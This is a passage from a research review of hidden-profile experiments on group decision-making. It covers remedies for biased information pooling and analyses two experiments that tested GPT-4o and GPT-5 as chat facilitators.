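| A | 2 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 46 | 51 | 47 |
| B | 3 / 3 | 7 / 3 | 46 | 56 | 60 |
| C | 4 / 2 | 4 / 6 | 59 | 49 | 52 |
| D | 6 / 2 | 6 / 4 | 60 | 55 | 55 |

Repetition raised B's rating by ten points and lowered C's by ten. Warning participants that some attributes might come up repeatedly, and telling them not to let this affect their evaluations, did not reduce the bias.

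The repeats in this experiment came from different voices, so listeners could have taken them as independent confirmation. In the second experiment, the same voice repeated each fact, and the bias was about as large. But these listeners were more sensitive to the real differences between applicants, and they gave D the highest rating.

The third experiment gave some participants a specific reason for distrust, such as that one speaker was promoting B to get help with coursework. These participants rated D at 66 and B at 53, whereas those without the explanation rated B slightly higher, at 60 to D's 57. So people could largely correct their ratings when they knew whom the repetition favoured and why. But they still remembered more of the repeated facts, recalling 11% of them and 5% of the others.

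Fiedler and colleagues' results suggest a risk with AI summaries, although they did not test them. Suppose an AI mediator summarises everything said so far after every six new facts. Shared facts tend to come up earlier, so they will appear in more of the summaries. If the three judges mention facts at the average rates calculated earlier, each shared fact will appear about 2.5 times across three summaries and each unshared fact about 1.8 times. Every summary would be accurate and complete when posted, but together they would give extra exposure to the facts that favour the decoy. Summaries that picked out the most discussed points would make the imbalance worse.

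A single list that the mediator updates in place would avoid this repetition. Written lists may also be safer than speech because readers can see that two entries are the same, while Fiedler and colleagues' listeners had nothing to look back at. In Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, the shared facts appeared on all three lists, but people who read the lists together did almost as well as people who saw each fact once. The small samples could hide a modest effect, though. An experiment that compares repeated summaries with one updated list would show whether written AI messages carry this risk.

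### From preference to choice

Brodbeck and colleagues combined most of these causes in their information asymmetries model, which gives the following sequence for a strong hidden profile.

1. The uneven distribution of facts leads members to prefer the decoy before they meet.
2. Members compare preferences, find that they agree and turn to settling the matter. This negotiation focus shortens the discussion, so fewer unshared facts come up.
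3. While they do talk, members mention and repeat shared facts, and facts that support their preference, more than other facts.
4. When a fact against the decoy does come up, members give it less credit because it contradicts their preference and nobody else can confirm it. They keep their preference, and the group chooses the decoy.

The last step also feeds back into the discussion, since members are more likely to bring up facts they consider strong. In a separate study, *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003) found that people preferred to discuss and ask for facts that fitted the option they favoured.

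According to the model, these biases always limit what members learn from one another, but they damage the decision only when members' own facts are misleading. If every judge's sheet had favoured A, the group could have chosen correctly by voting immediately. Discussion can therefore beat a vote only when members' own facts mislead them and they weigh the pooled facts evenly.

A mediator that fixes only one step in this sequence may not visibly improve decisions. Extra time may bring out facts that members then discount, and open-minded members cannot use facts that nobody mentions. For the three judges, when fewer facts come up, a smaller discount is enough to stop them from outweighing B's two-point lead. If all eight facts that a judge lacks come up, they outweigh the lead unless the judge discounts them by at least 75%. If only four come up, a 50% discount is enough.

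Brodbeck and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested all the links between the biases. They expected, for example, that bargaining would make members judge facts more one-sidedly, but they had no direct evidence of this.

### Evidence that limits this explanation

If early preferences cause many of the wrong choices, groups should choose better when their members have not formed any. Reimer, Reimer and Hinsz reported in 2010 that they do, which fits the gap between 25% and 78% among individuals. The result also suggests that the classic experiments overstate the problem for groups whose members arrive undecided, because Stasser and Titus, Lightle and colleagues, and Faulmüller and colleagues all had members state a preference before the discussion. A committee of undecided members may need less help.

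The evidence that people judge new facts unfairly is also mixed. Rothmund and colleagues found no significant overall bias in how participants rated unshared facts. The bias was clearer for shared facts, but participants had read those before they chose, so the ratings may partly reflect why they chose as they did. Someone who cares most about foreign languages will prefer the candidate who speaks several and rate that fact as important, even if they judge the facts fairly.

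A group can still choose correctly when all its members start out preferring the wrong option. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three choosing among four candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed succeeded more often, even when all of them were wrong. The individual preference effect alone would not predict this difference, so the discussion itself must matter too.

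The effect may also depend on the kind of facts involved. The groups that Lightle and colleagues studied nearly always followed their own checklists, whatever members had preferred beforehand. Each rating had a fixed value in money, so members could not easily decide that an inconvenient fact mattered less. They could do that much more easily with written descriptions of a candidate's character. An AI mediator tested only with numerical ratings might therefore look better at changing minds than it would in a discussion where members must judge how much each fact matters.

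## Which remedies worked before language models?

A remedy should lead members to mention more unshared facts and more groups to choose the best option. The first result isn't enough, because members may still discount the facts they hear.

The total amount of talk is a poor substitute for either test. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave half of the information to all three members and divided the rest among them. Groups made better decisions when they discussed more unshared information, but the amount of shared information they discussed made no difference.

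### Group support software

The closest forerunner of the AI mediator is the group support system (GSS), software that lets people in a meeting type comments on networked computers, read one another's comments and vote. The comments stay on the screen and are often anonymous. In principle, this should help bring out unshared facts, since everyone can contribute at once and a junior member can contradict the others without being identified.

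In *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making*, Dennis (1996) compared groups that talked with groups that used a group support system (GSS) on a hidden profile task. The talking groups exchanged only a small part of their information and made poor decisions. The GSS groups exchanged about 50% more, which was enough for all of them to identify the best option, but only one group chose it.

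Dennis suggested several explanations. Members may have been unable to fit the new facts into what they already knew, or the way they used the software may have interfered with their thinking. Typed comments may have been less noticeable than spoken ones. Anonymity and delayed feedback may also have made the new facts less credible, partly because members can't question the person who supplied a fact if they don't know who it was. If so, designers face a dilemma, because anonymity also makes it safer to contradict the group.

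A follow-up experiment found that the software's effect depended on how opinion was divided. Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor (1997), in *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making*, compared groups that had a clear majority and minority with groups that had no majority preference. In groups with a majority and minority, the software increased information exchange and improved decisions without taking more time. The researchers concluded that it had helped the minority overcome the group's inertia. In groups with no majority preference, the software also increased information exchange, but decisions got worse and took longer, mainly because members did not process and use the information they received. An evaluator who measured only information exchange would have missed this difference and counted both results as successes.

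*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) gives a model that helps explain these results. In this model, groups have to both discuss and process their information intensively and without bias. The GSS made the discussion more intensive but left members to do the processing themselves.

Boyle, Wolfe and Kimble (1997), in *Overcoming Groupthink Bias with Groupware*, tried a different kind of software in a study for the US Air Force. It collected information from each member separately and displayed the combined result in a grid on a screen before the group discussed it. Groups of four ranked three fictional companies' proposals for an intelligence-gathering system by counting how many of ten criteria each one met. The best proposal met eight, but the researchers had scattered those eight facts among the members so that it looked mediocre to each of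 them. Groups without the software had the same grid on paper.

Boyle and colleagues also gave some groups time to work alone before the meeting. Groups that had this time but no software usually failed. The researchers had predicted this because they expected time alone to strengthen members' first impressions and the display to correct them. Across all groups, the benefit of the display fell just short of statistical significance, but the experiment had only 48 groups in five conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

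Human facilitators have also improved meetings without clearly improving results. *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* tested facilitators and group support software, separately and together. Facilitators improved group processes and cohesion, but the software alone did not. Neither had a significant effect on performance. The quality of the facilitator also mattered, which is a reason not to judge AI facilitation in general by one version of one system.

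### Telling groups that a correct answer exists

Groups may give up looking for decisive evidence if they think they are only comparing opinions. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) had university students read a murder mystery and then meet in groups to identify the culprit. They led some groups to believe they had enough evidence to determine who was guilty, and others to believe they did not. When the critical clues were unshared, 67% of the groups that expected to solve the case named the guilty suspect, compared with 35% of the groups that expected only to make a judgement.

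The groups that expected to solve the case also focused more on the critical clues. Changing what a group believed about its task therefore helped on both tests, without adding facts or changing who knew what.

The same instruction helped much less when groups chose among job candidates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told every group that one candidate was clearly the best given all the information, and that each member had some facts the others lacked. They also entered members of successful groups into a raffle for music vouchers. Yet only 2 of the 28 groups whose three members all started with the same wrong preference found the best candidate.

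The difference may come from the kind of evidence. In a murder mystery, one clue can rule out a suspect, but group members can easily discount a single weakness in a job candidate. An AI mediator could give either kind of group the instruction, but in a real meeting it usually wouldn't know whether the instruction was true. It could more honestly say that members may have different information and that together they may know enough to settle the question.

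### Norms of critical thinking

*Quality of decision making and group norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001) compared groups whose norm was to think critically with groups whose norm was to maintain consensus. In two studies using a modified version of the original hidden profile task, critical norms improved decisions but consensus norms did not.

The improvement seems to have come from how members judged the facts. Groups with a consensus norm valued shared information more highly than groups with a critical norm did, and these valuations predicted the decisions. Critical norms therefore complement a GSS, which gets more facts into the discussion but does not make members take them seriously.

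In the second study, the norms had no effect on people who decided alone. Postmes and colleagues took this as a sign that the norm works through the group and doesn't simply make each person a more careful reader. An AI mediator that asks for critical thinking in its opening message may therefore achieve little unless members start to expect criticism from one another.

### Announcing who knows what

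Members can ask for unshared facts more easily if they know who is likely to have them. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member's version contained only some of the critical clues. Groups mentioned more unshared clues and were more likely to name the culprit when the researchers told members who had extra information about each suspect.

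Privately telling individual members which suspect they would receive more information about did not have these benefits, so their colleagues also had to know their speciality.

Brodbeck and colleagues explain why telling a group who its experts are could improve both the exchange of facts and their use. Members can ask the right person for information, and that expert has a reason to focus on facts the others lack. When an expert mentions an unshared fact, the others can trust it because of the expert's role, even though none of them can confirm it.

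There is stronger evidence that groups discuss more unshared information when members know one another's areas of expertise than that they solve more hidden profiles. Brodbeck and colleagues cite several experiments for the effect on discussion, including Stasser, Vaughan and Stewart's *Pooling Unshared Information* (2000), but only the 1995 experiment for the effect on solving hidden profiles.

The number of members who know who the expert is may also matter. In research described by Social Science Space, groups made a decision about a fictional company, and one member of each group had more information than the others. Groups discussed unique information much more thoroughly when a majority of members knew who the expert was than when half or fewer did. An AI mediator should therefore tell the whole group, not just the chair, who covers which topic.

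Telling a group who its experts are doesn't keep those experts on their subjects. Brodbeck and colleagues note that experts tend to stray into other areas, where they often mention facts that everyone knows, and that groups seldom have a norm against this. A mediator could take the topics one at a time and ask the expert on each to speak first.

### Real disagreement before discussion

Disagreement may have failed to help Stasser and Titus's groups in 1985 because many members did not form the preferences their sheets were meant to produce. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a later calculation that members' preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 groups, about a quarter of the total.

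An earlier experiment by the same five researchers, published in 2002, had more encouraging results. Half of the groups succeeded when all three members preferred different candidates, compared with 5% when two members disagreed with the third and none when all three agreed. But there were only three candidates, so when all three members disagreed, one of them must have favoured the best candidate from the start. The experiment therefore could not show whether groups did better because they disagreed or because one member was already right.

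Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem in 2006 by adding a fourth candidate. Groups of three chose a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the other three had four strengths and six weaknesses. On each member's sheet, however, the best candidate had three strengths and three weaknesses, while the others had four strengths and two weaknesses. The researchers first asked participants for their preferences, then used the answers to form the groups.

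| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped when no member favoured the best candidate, raising the solution rate from 7% in unanimous groups to 26%. This is the most interesting result for theories of group decisions, because counting votes can't explain how a group chooses an option that nobody supported. It is also the most fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of the 28 unanimous groups had succeeded.

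Stronger evidence supports the benefit of having one member who favoured the best candidate. These supporters had no more information than anyone else and were outnumbered two to one, but their groups chose the best candidate 62% of the time. If each member had been equally likely to get their way, the rate would have been 33%. However, the researchers could not assign supporters entirely at random, because they depended on how many participants happened to prefer the best candidate.

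The amount of disagreement made no difference to the solution rate. Groups with one dissenter succeeded 44% of the time, and groups in which everyone disagreed succeeded 43% of the time.

In recordings of the discussions, groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of all the facts, compared with 54% for unanimous groups, and talked for an average of 26 minutes instead of 15. Members of one unanimous group compared preferences, found that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any facts. Four unanimous groups said nothing about the best candidate.

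Groups that disagreed mentioned more unshared facts than unanimous groups did, but they also mentioned more shared ones, so the balance between the two hardly changed. Disagreement had a clearer effect on what groups repeated. Unanimous groups repeated shared facts and facts that supported the speaker's preference more often than other facts, while groups that disagreed repeated facts more evenly.

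The researchers used a statistical analysis to trace the better decisions to the amount of discussion about the best candidate. Unanimous groups mentioned 46% of the facts about this candidate. Groups that disagreed mentioned 58% if no member supported the best candidate, and 77% if a member did. This suggests that a mediator could help by making sure the group discusses every option, including those that nobody favours. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because a group that is starting to like a candidate will talk about that person more.

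Even with these longer discussions, many groups failed to use what they had heard. Across all groups with a hidden profile, members mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. If they had mentioned facts about all four candidates at these rates, the best candidate would have been about two points ahead of each rival on the average group's list. Yet only 35% of these groups chose that candidate.

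### Real dissent and the devil's advocate

Most organisations cannot choose committee members by their preferences. An easier approach is to assign a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whatever they privately believe. Reviews cited by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that this and similar techniques improve group decisions. But the techniques also give the discussion more structure, which could account for the improvement.

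Devil's advocates have had mixed results with hidden profiles. The experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more affective conflict (personal friction), which could make the decision harder to carry out. The paper recommends the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, and notes that similar experiments suggest a smaller benefit when the hidden profile is stronger.

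Brodbeck and colleagues cite a less favourable experiment by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and Frey, in which simulated dissent did not seem to change groups' handling of information enough to improve their decisions. When Brodbeck and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear why simulated dissent works less well than real dissent.

One possible reason is that groups can ignore a devil's advocate but have to deal with a real dissenter. The experiment on choosing a pilot required a unanimous decision, so members who disagreed could not finish until someone changed their mind. A devil's advocate can stop objecting as soon as the exercise is over. An AI mediator that raises objections is in much the same position, since it usually has no vote and members know it has no stake in the outcome.

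A mediator may do better to protect existing disagreement. It could ask members privately for their preferences and use the answers to decide how long to keep the discussion going. A unanimous group would need the most encouragement to continue, because its members have the least reason to examine the facts. The mediator should not announce the preferences, because that draws attention away from new facts. Groups that disagree can still do better than groups that agree, but both might do better if members heard the facts before each other's preferences.

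### Lists, training and leaders

Different methods of structured discussion help at different stages. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* tested a method for using facts once they are available. Participants who listed and organised all the information about the options were more likely to identify both the best and the worst one. They decided individually, so the experiment shows that a list can help people overcome a mistaken preference, but not that a group will list the right facts.

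Training in group decision-making works at the earlier stage. Trained groups in Larson and colleagues' study discussed more of the unshared facts, which groups most needed to hear, but as with disagreement, they also discussed more of the shared ones.

Leaders can also manage the flow of information by asking questions and repeating what others have said. In their 1996 study of three-person teams of physicians, Larson and colleagues found that team leaders repeated substantially more case information than other members did. The leaders also repeated unshared information at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on, which could keep the team from forgetting facts after one mention.

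Larson and colleagues later examined how this behaviour related to the quality of the diagnoses. Leaders asked more questions than their teammates and were more likely to repeat shared facts and, over time, unshared ones too. Teams that pooled more unshared information made more accurate diagnoses. Repeating information, whether shared or unshared, was related to the bias in their diagnoses but not to the accuracy. These results suggest that a mediator would help more by asking for new facts than by restating old ones. They are only correlations, however, because the researchers observed the leaders without instructing any of them to ask or repeat more.

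In an experiment on leadership style, Larson and colleagues found that directive leaders were more likely than participative ones to repeat information, especially unshared information. Which style led to better decisions depended on the information the leader had beforehand. A leader who steers the discussion can draw attention to a neglected fact, but can also steer the group towards whatever the leader's own information suggests. An AI facilitator without any facts about the options avoids that risk, but it can't identify which of the facts mentioned are the neglected ones.

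### What an AI would need to know

An AI mediator could use several of these remedies without knowing any of the facts. It could tell members that they have different information, encourage criticism, let everyone type at once, keep a list of facts for each option and make sure that the group discusses all the options. It could also read the list and respond to it, which the GSS in the 1990s did not do. If a group was about to choose an option with more listed weaknesses than strengths, the mediator could ask members to explain why. This would address the problem Dennis found, that groups had enough information but did not use it.

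To make use of real disagreement, the mediator would need to know members' preferences, which it could ask for privately. To announce experts, it would need to know who has information about which topic. The researcher can supply this in an experiment, and in a real meeting the mediator could ask members at the start what each has read or worked on. Neither approach requires the mediator to know the facts themselves, though members may not realise which parts of their knowledge are unusual.

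Repeating unshared facts selectively is harder, because the mediator has to know which facts only one member had. After someone mentions a fact, it could ask whether anyone else already knew it. But if nobody did, the group would learn that no one else can confirm the fact, and members may trust it less. An AI playing devil's advocate faces a similar limit. It can ask what might be wrong with the favourite without having any facts, but it needs information about the options to raise a specific objection, and its help then becomes a content intervention.

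Few of these remedies have a long record of success. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the search for effective interventions had not been very successful. They cited two experiments from the 1990s in which more intensive discussion did not significantly improve decisions. Their own result for groups in which nobody favoured the best candidate reversed the 1985 failure, but it rests on only 14 successful groups. The table shows each remedy's results on the two tests.

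| Remedy | Did members mention more unshared facts? | Did more groups choose the best option? |
|---|---|---|
| GSS, 1996 experiment | Groups exchanged about 50% more information | No, only one GSS group succeeded |
| GSS, 1997 experiment | Groups exchanged more information | Decisions improved with a majority and minority, but got worse with no majority |
| Display of members' combined information | The software collected it before discussion | Overall benefit not statistically significant |
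| Saying that the evidence is sufficient | Groups focused more on critical clues | Yes, 67% against 35% |
| Critical-thinking norms | Benefit came from how members valued facts | Decisions improved in two studies |
| Announcing who knows what | Yes, in several experiments | Yes, in one experiment |
| Real dissent, nobody favouring the best option | Yes, along with more shared facts | Yes, 26% against 7% |
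| Real dissent, one member favouring the best option | Yes, along with more shared facts | Yes, 62% against 7% |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Little useful change in one experiment | Mixed results |
| Listing and organising facts | Tested on individuals, not groups | Individuals chose better |
| Training in group decisions | Yes, along with more shared facts | No clear evidence |
| Leaders who ask and repeat | Participative leaders drew out more of both kinds | Depended on the leader's style and information |

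## Does an AI facilitator without inside knowledge improve decisions?

Two large experiments have tested AI facilitators that could read a group's conversation but had no information about how good each option was, and their results conflict. Alsobay and colleagues found that an AI facilitator led groups to mention more facts but did not improve their choices. Córdova and colleagues found that AI facilitators made groups much more likely to choose the best option unanimously. The experiments used different tasks and facilitators. They also defined success differently, which makes the gain in the second experiment harder to interpret.

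### More facts but no better choices

Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups of five to one of four conditions. Some groups had no help. Others saw a message at the start saying that people might have different information and should share everything relevant. A third set had a sixth participant, an untrained volunteer, as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, as facilitator.

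The core instructions for both the human and AI facilitators were to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of each city's pros and cons. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds and also replied whenever a member addressed it. Groups discussed the three cities in a text chat for exactly ten minutes. Members could look at their own facts throughout, but the software stopped them from pasting their whole sheet into the chat.

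The researchers had chosen the number of facts mentioned, out of 30, as their main outcome. Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help, 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator and 1.6 more than groups that saw the opening message. Neither the message nor the human facilitator produced a statistically significant increase over no help. Participants in groups with the AI did not send more messages than other participants, so they fit more facts into conversations of similar length.

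Much of the increase seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. The AI did not raise the number of new facts from each group's most active member, but it made it more likely that every member would add at least one. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, and nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never did so. Some participants welcomed these prompts, while others felt singled out.

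| Condition | Groups | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups choosing the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 39% | 31% |
| Opening message | 71 | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 70 | 61% | 23% |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Sixteen groups succeeded with the AI, compared with 22 that had no help. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The results are consistent with a small benefit but make a large one unlikely on this task.

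The way the researchers distributed the facts may partly explain why the extra facts did so little. Eldoron, the best city, has seven strengths, five of which each appear on only one member's sheet. The same is true of two of the three weaknesses of Myloria, the decoy. Three of the five members hold all seven of these facts between them, and the other two have no unshared facts. When a facilitator gets one of those two to speak, participation rises and the member may raise a fact new to the discussion, but it will be one that another member could also have mentioned.

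If a group mentioned all 30 facts, Eldoron would finish four points ahead of Myloria. A random selection of 2.9 extra facts would move the balance towards Eldoron by about 0.4 points (2.9 × 4/30). If the extra facts all came from the 15 unshared ones, which favour Eldoron by seven points, the shift would be about 1.4 points (2.9 × 7/15). Members' own sheets put Myloria one or two points ahead, so even a 1.4-point shift would barely cancel the decoy's lead.

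Groups also made poor use of the facts they mentioned. Those facts favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator, but only 23% chose it. Getting more information into the discussion was not enough to improve decisions, as Dennis also found when he tested group support software in 1996.

### More groups agreeing on the best candidate

Córdova and colleagues asked 138 groups of three people to choose a professor from three candidates. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. All members saw the same four attributes, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and checked that they understood this. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

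| Attributes | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that everyone saw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All six on member 1's sheet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All six on member 2's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All six on member 3's sheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best by a margin of one rating. Member 1 favours A from the start, while the other two favour B and C. Members chatted by text for at least five minutes and could keep their sheets in view. They then voted separately, and each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for A.

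A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third had a shared AI facilitator whose messages everyone saw. In the remaining groups, each member had a private AI facilitator whose messages only that member saw. All the facilitators used GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model.

Whenever someone posted in the chat, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three kinds of message would be: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to someone who had said little, or a devil's advocate argument against an emerging consensus. If the highest rating was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind. If a member posted before GPT-5 had finished, the system discarded its draft and reassessed the conversation. Almost every participant with an AI facilitator received a summary. A devil's advocate message reached 56% of those with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one.

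Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) voted unanimously for A. With private facilitators, 26 of 46 groups (57%) did so, as did 26 of 46 with a shared facilitator. If AI had no effect, a difference this large between the facilitated groups and the others would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The analysis leaves out 48 groups, mostly because at least one member did not cast a final vote. The researchers set these exclusion rules in advance, but the comparison could still be biased if the AI affected who stayed to vote.

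The shared facilitator also brought out more of the facts that mattered. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six unshared ratings of candidate A, compared with 1.7 for groups without help. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not significantly higher than without help, but they repeated shared information only about half as often, once the researchers adjusted for how many messages they sent and how many different attributes they discussed.

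Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions about their experience, even though both arrangements had the same success rate. Some participants with a private facilitator disliked that members were receiving different messages.

### Did the AI mainly help groups agree?

A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator could raise the success rate either by helping members work out that A was best or by persuading a lone holdout to join two members who already favoured it. In the second case, more groups would succeed even though no more of them had a majority for A.

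Agreement did rise sharply. Córdova and colleagues report odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75 for unanimous votes, which correspond to the following numbers of groups.

| Final vote | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that chose A | 65% | 70% | 68% |

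Unanimous groups were right about as often with an AI facilitator as without one. The share of groups that were unanimous changed more, rising from 50% to about 82%. If unanimous groups had still been right 65% of the time, that rise alone would have increased the success rate from 33% to 53%. It actually rose to 57%, so greater agreement accounts arithmetically for about 21 of the 24 percentage points gained.

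This does not prove that the AI improved only agreement. The facilitators changed which groups became unanimous, so the unanimous groups in the three conditions may not be comparable. The AI may have helped groups that found the task difficult become unanimous, in which case keeping accuracy at nearly 70% would be an achievement. Also, only 23 groups without a facilitator were unanimous, too few to estimate their accuracy precisely.

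The additional unanimous groups mostly chose the right candidate, A. Together, the two AI conditions had 29 more unanimous groups than expected from the rate without a facilitator, and 22 more groups that were unanimous for A. If these 29 groups had chosen at random, only about ten would have picked A. But they would not have needed any new insight if most already had two members in favour of A and the AI only helped win over the third.

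The split groups' votes could settle this question, but Córdova and colleagues report accuracy only for unanimous votes. Suppose a majority were enough for success. If half of the split groups in every condition had a majority for A, 58% of groups would have succeeded without a facilitator and about 66% with one, so the gain would shrink from 24 points to 8. If none did, the gain would still be 24 points, and if all did, groups without a facilitator would have done better than those with one.

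Other evidence is also mixed on whether the AI mainly promoted agreement. Groups with either kind of AI facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice of candidate, adjusted for how much they talked. Groups with private facilitators also did as well as groups with a shared one, though they did not clearly bring up more of the unshared facts about A. Both findings fit that explanation. But the shared facilitator did bring out more of those facts, and devil's advocate messages should make hasty agreement less likely.

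Agreement has some value of its own. These participants could earn their bonus only by voting together, and many real committees also have to reach a common decision. But helping a group agree on an option is different from helping it find the best one. It can also do harm, because a group that unanimously picks the wrong candidate has no dissenting votes that might prompt it to reconsider. Groups with AI made slightly more unanimous wrong choices, but the difference could be due to chance.

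The experiment therefore gives good evidence that AI facilitators can help groups reach a correct unanimous decision, but much weaker evidence that the AI helped members recognise which candidate was best.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict between the two experiments. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, groups with an AI facilitator had 0.65 times the odds of success of groups without help. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, they had 2.69 times the odds. If the AI had the same effect in both, a gap this wide would appear only about 1% of the time. However, the experiments differed in many ways, so the conflict can't be attributed to any single difference.

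| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' own facts | All favour the same decoy | Each member's favour a different candidate, and one member's favour the best |
| How to judge the options | Left to the group | Count the exceptional ratings |
| Bonus for the right choice | None | $1.50 each, if unanimous |
| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
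| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it rated a message as helpful enough |
| Success | Most members report that the group chose the best city | All members vote for the best candidate |

The definition of success could explain much of the conflict. Alsobay and colleagues asked each member which city the group had chosen, and all members gave the same answer in 254 of the 281 groups (90%). That left an AI facilitator little room to raise the success rate by increasing agreement. There was far more room in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, where half of the groups without a facilitator ended in a split vote. One would expect these results if AI facilitators are good at producing agreement but do little to improve judgement.

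The tasks also differed in difficulty. Alsobay and colleagues used a strong hidden profile, so a group could talk for ten minutes without anyone making a case for Eldoron. In Córdova and colleagues' groups, one member had a reason to argue for A from the start, and the other two did not agree on an alternative. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' 2006 experiment, groups with one member who favoured the right candidate did far better than groups whose members all favoured the same wrong one. Groups without help had similar success rates in the two AI experiments, 31% and 33%, but the tasks were not necessarily equally hard, because Córdova and colleagues required a unanimous vote.

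Disagreement may also have made the AI's job easier, because a devil's advocate with no facts of its own can only build a case from what members have said. If someone has already praised A, the AI can bring A up again when the group is about to choose B. It would struggle to argue for Eldoron if nobody had mentioned more than one or two of its strengths. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not all lean towards the same wrong candidate, and suggest testing the facilitator on a harder task in which everyone does.

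Participants knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the right one, which gave the AI's summaries unusual power. GPT-5's instructions included an example summary that counted the exceptional, good and average ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. A summary like this gave participants the totals they needed to choose. Once all the exceptional ratings had come up, an accurate summary would show A ahead by four to three. An early summary could mislead, though, because C was ahead on the four attributes that everyone saw.

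GPT-4o also kept track of pros and cons for Alsobay and colleagues' groups, but nobody told the groups how to weigh them. This made it easier for participants to discount inconvenient facts, and someone who preferred Myloria for its nightlife was not clearly wrong. Many real decisions are more like this than like counting ratings.

Córdova and colleagues' facilitators also had some inside knowledge, although they did not know any ratings. The shared facilitator's instructions listed all ten attributes and which member held which ones. It could see that nobody had mentioned teaching, for example, and ask the one person who knew about it. GPT-4o had only the members' and cities' names, general instructions, the time and the transcript, so it could tell that someone was silent but not what information that person had yet to share.

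However, the gain can't have required a complete list of who held what. The private facilitators' instructions named only the shared attributes and the two that their own member held, and their groups succeeded just as often.

The newer model and its better timing may have helped too. GPT-4o sent each group an average of seven messages of 79 words, or roughly 550 words in ten minutes, while human facilitators sent about 80 words in total. Reading the AI's messages left members less time to weigh the facts. Participants rated the AI as better than the human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising it, but also as more distracting, and some complained of repetition and feeling rushed.

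A small study with a different task supports the concern about timing. In *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles In Collaborative Problem-Solving* (2026), Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues had six teams of four solve digital escape-room puzzles under a time limit. An AI facilitator posted a summary every three minutes, as well as time reminders and suggestions for dividing the work. Team members found the summaries long, redundant and late, and felt that they had little effect on success. Timing can also matter when an AI supplies facts. *It Depends on the Timing* (2023) reports that teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of the discussion rather than the second.

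None of these studies isolates the effect of letting a model choose when to speak. Córdova and colleagues did not test a version of their facilitator that posted on a fixed schedule, so it is unclear whether the timing, the devil's advocate messages or the summaries made the difference. The most informative next step would be to run their facilitator on Alsobay and colleagues' task, where nearly all groups already agree and members share a decoy. If it raised the success rate there, the case that AI facilitators improve judgement would be much stronger. Alsobay and colleagues have released their software and data, so this test is practical.

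The effect of group size is harder to assess. A group of five has more people who might stay silent, so a facilitator has more to do, but it also has more opinions to change. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, so comparing them provides little evidence about whether AI facilitators work better in small groups.

### Asking for facts and organising them

*The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a master's thesis from Taiwan (Hsu, 2026), separated two jobs that both of the large experiments combined. In this smaller experiment, groups of three people and one AI agent worked on a hidden profile task in a chat on the messaging app LINE. One version of the agent asked members for information, another pulled together what they had said, and a third did both. In the control condition, the agent was present but did not intervene.

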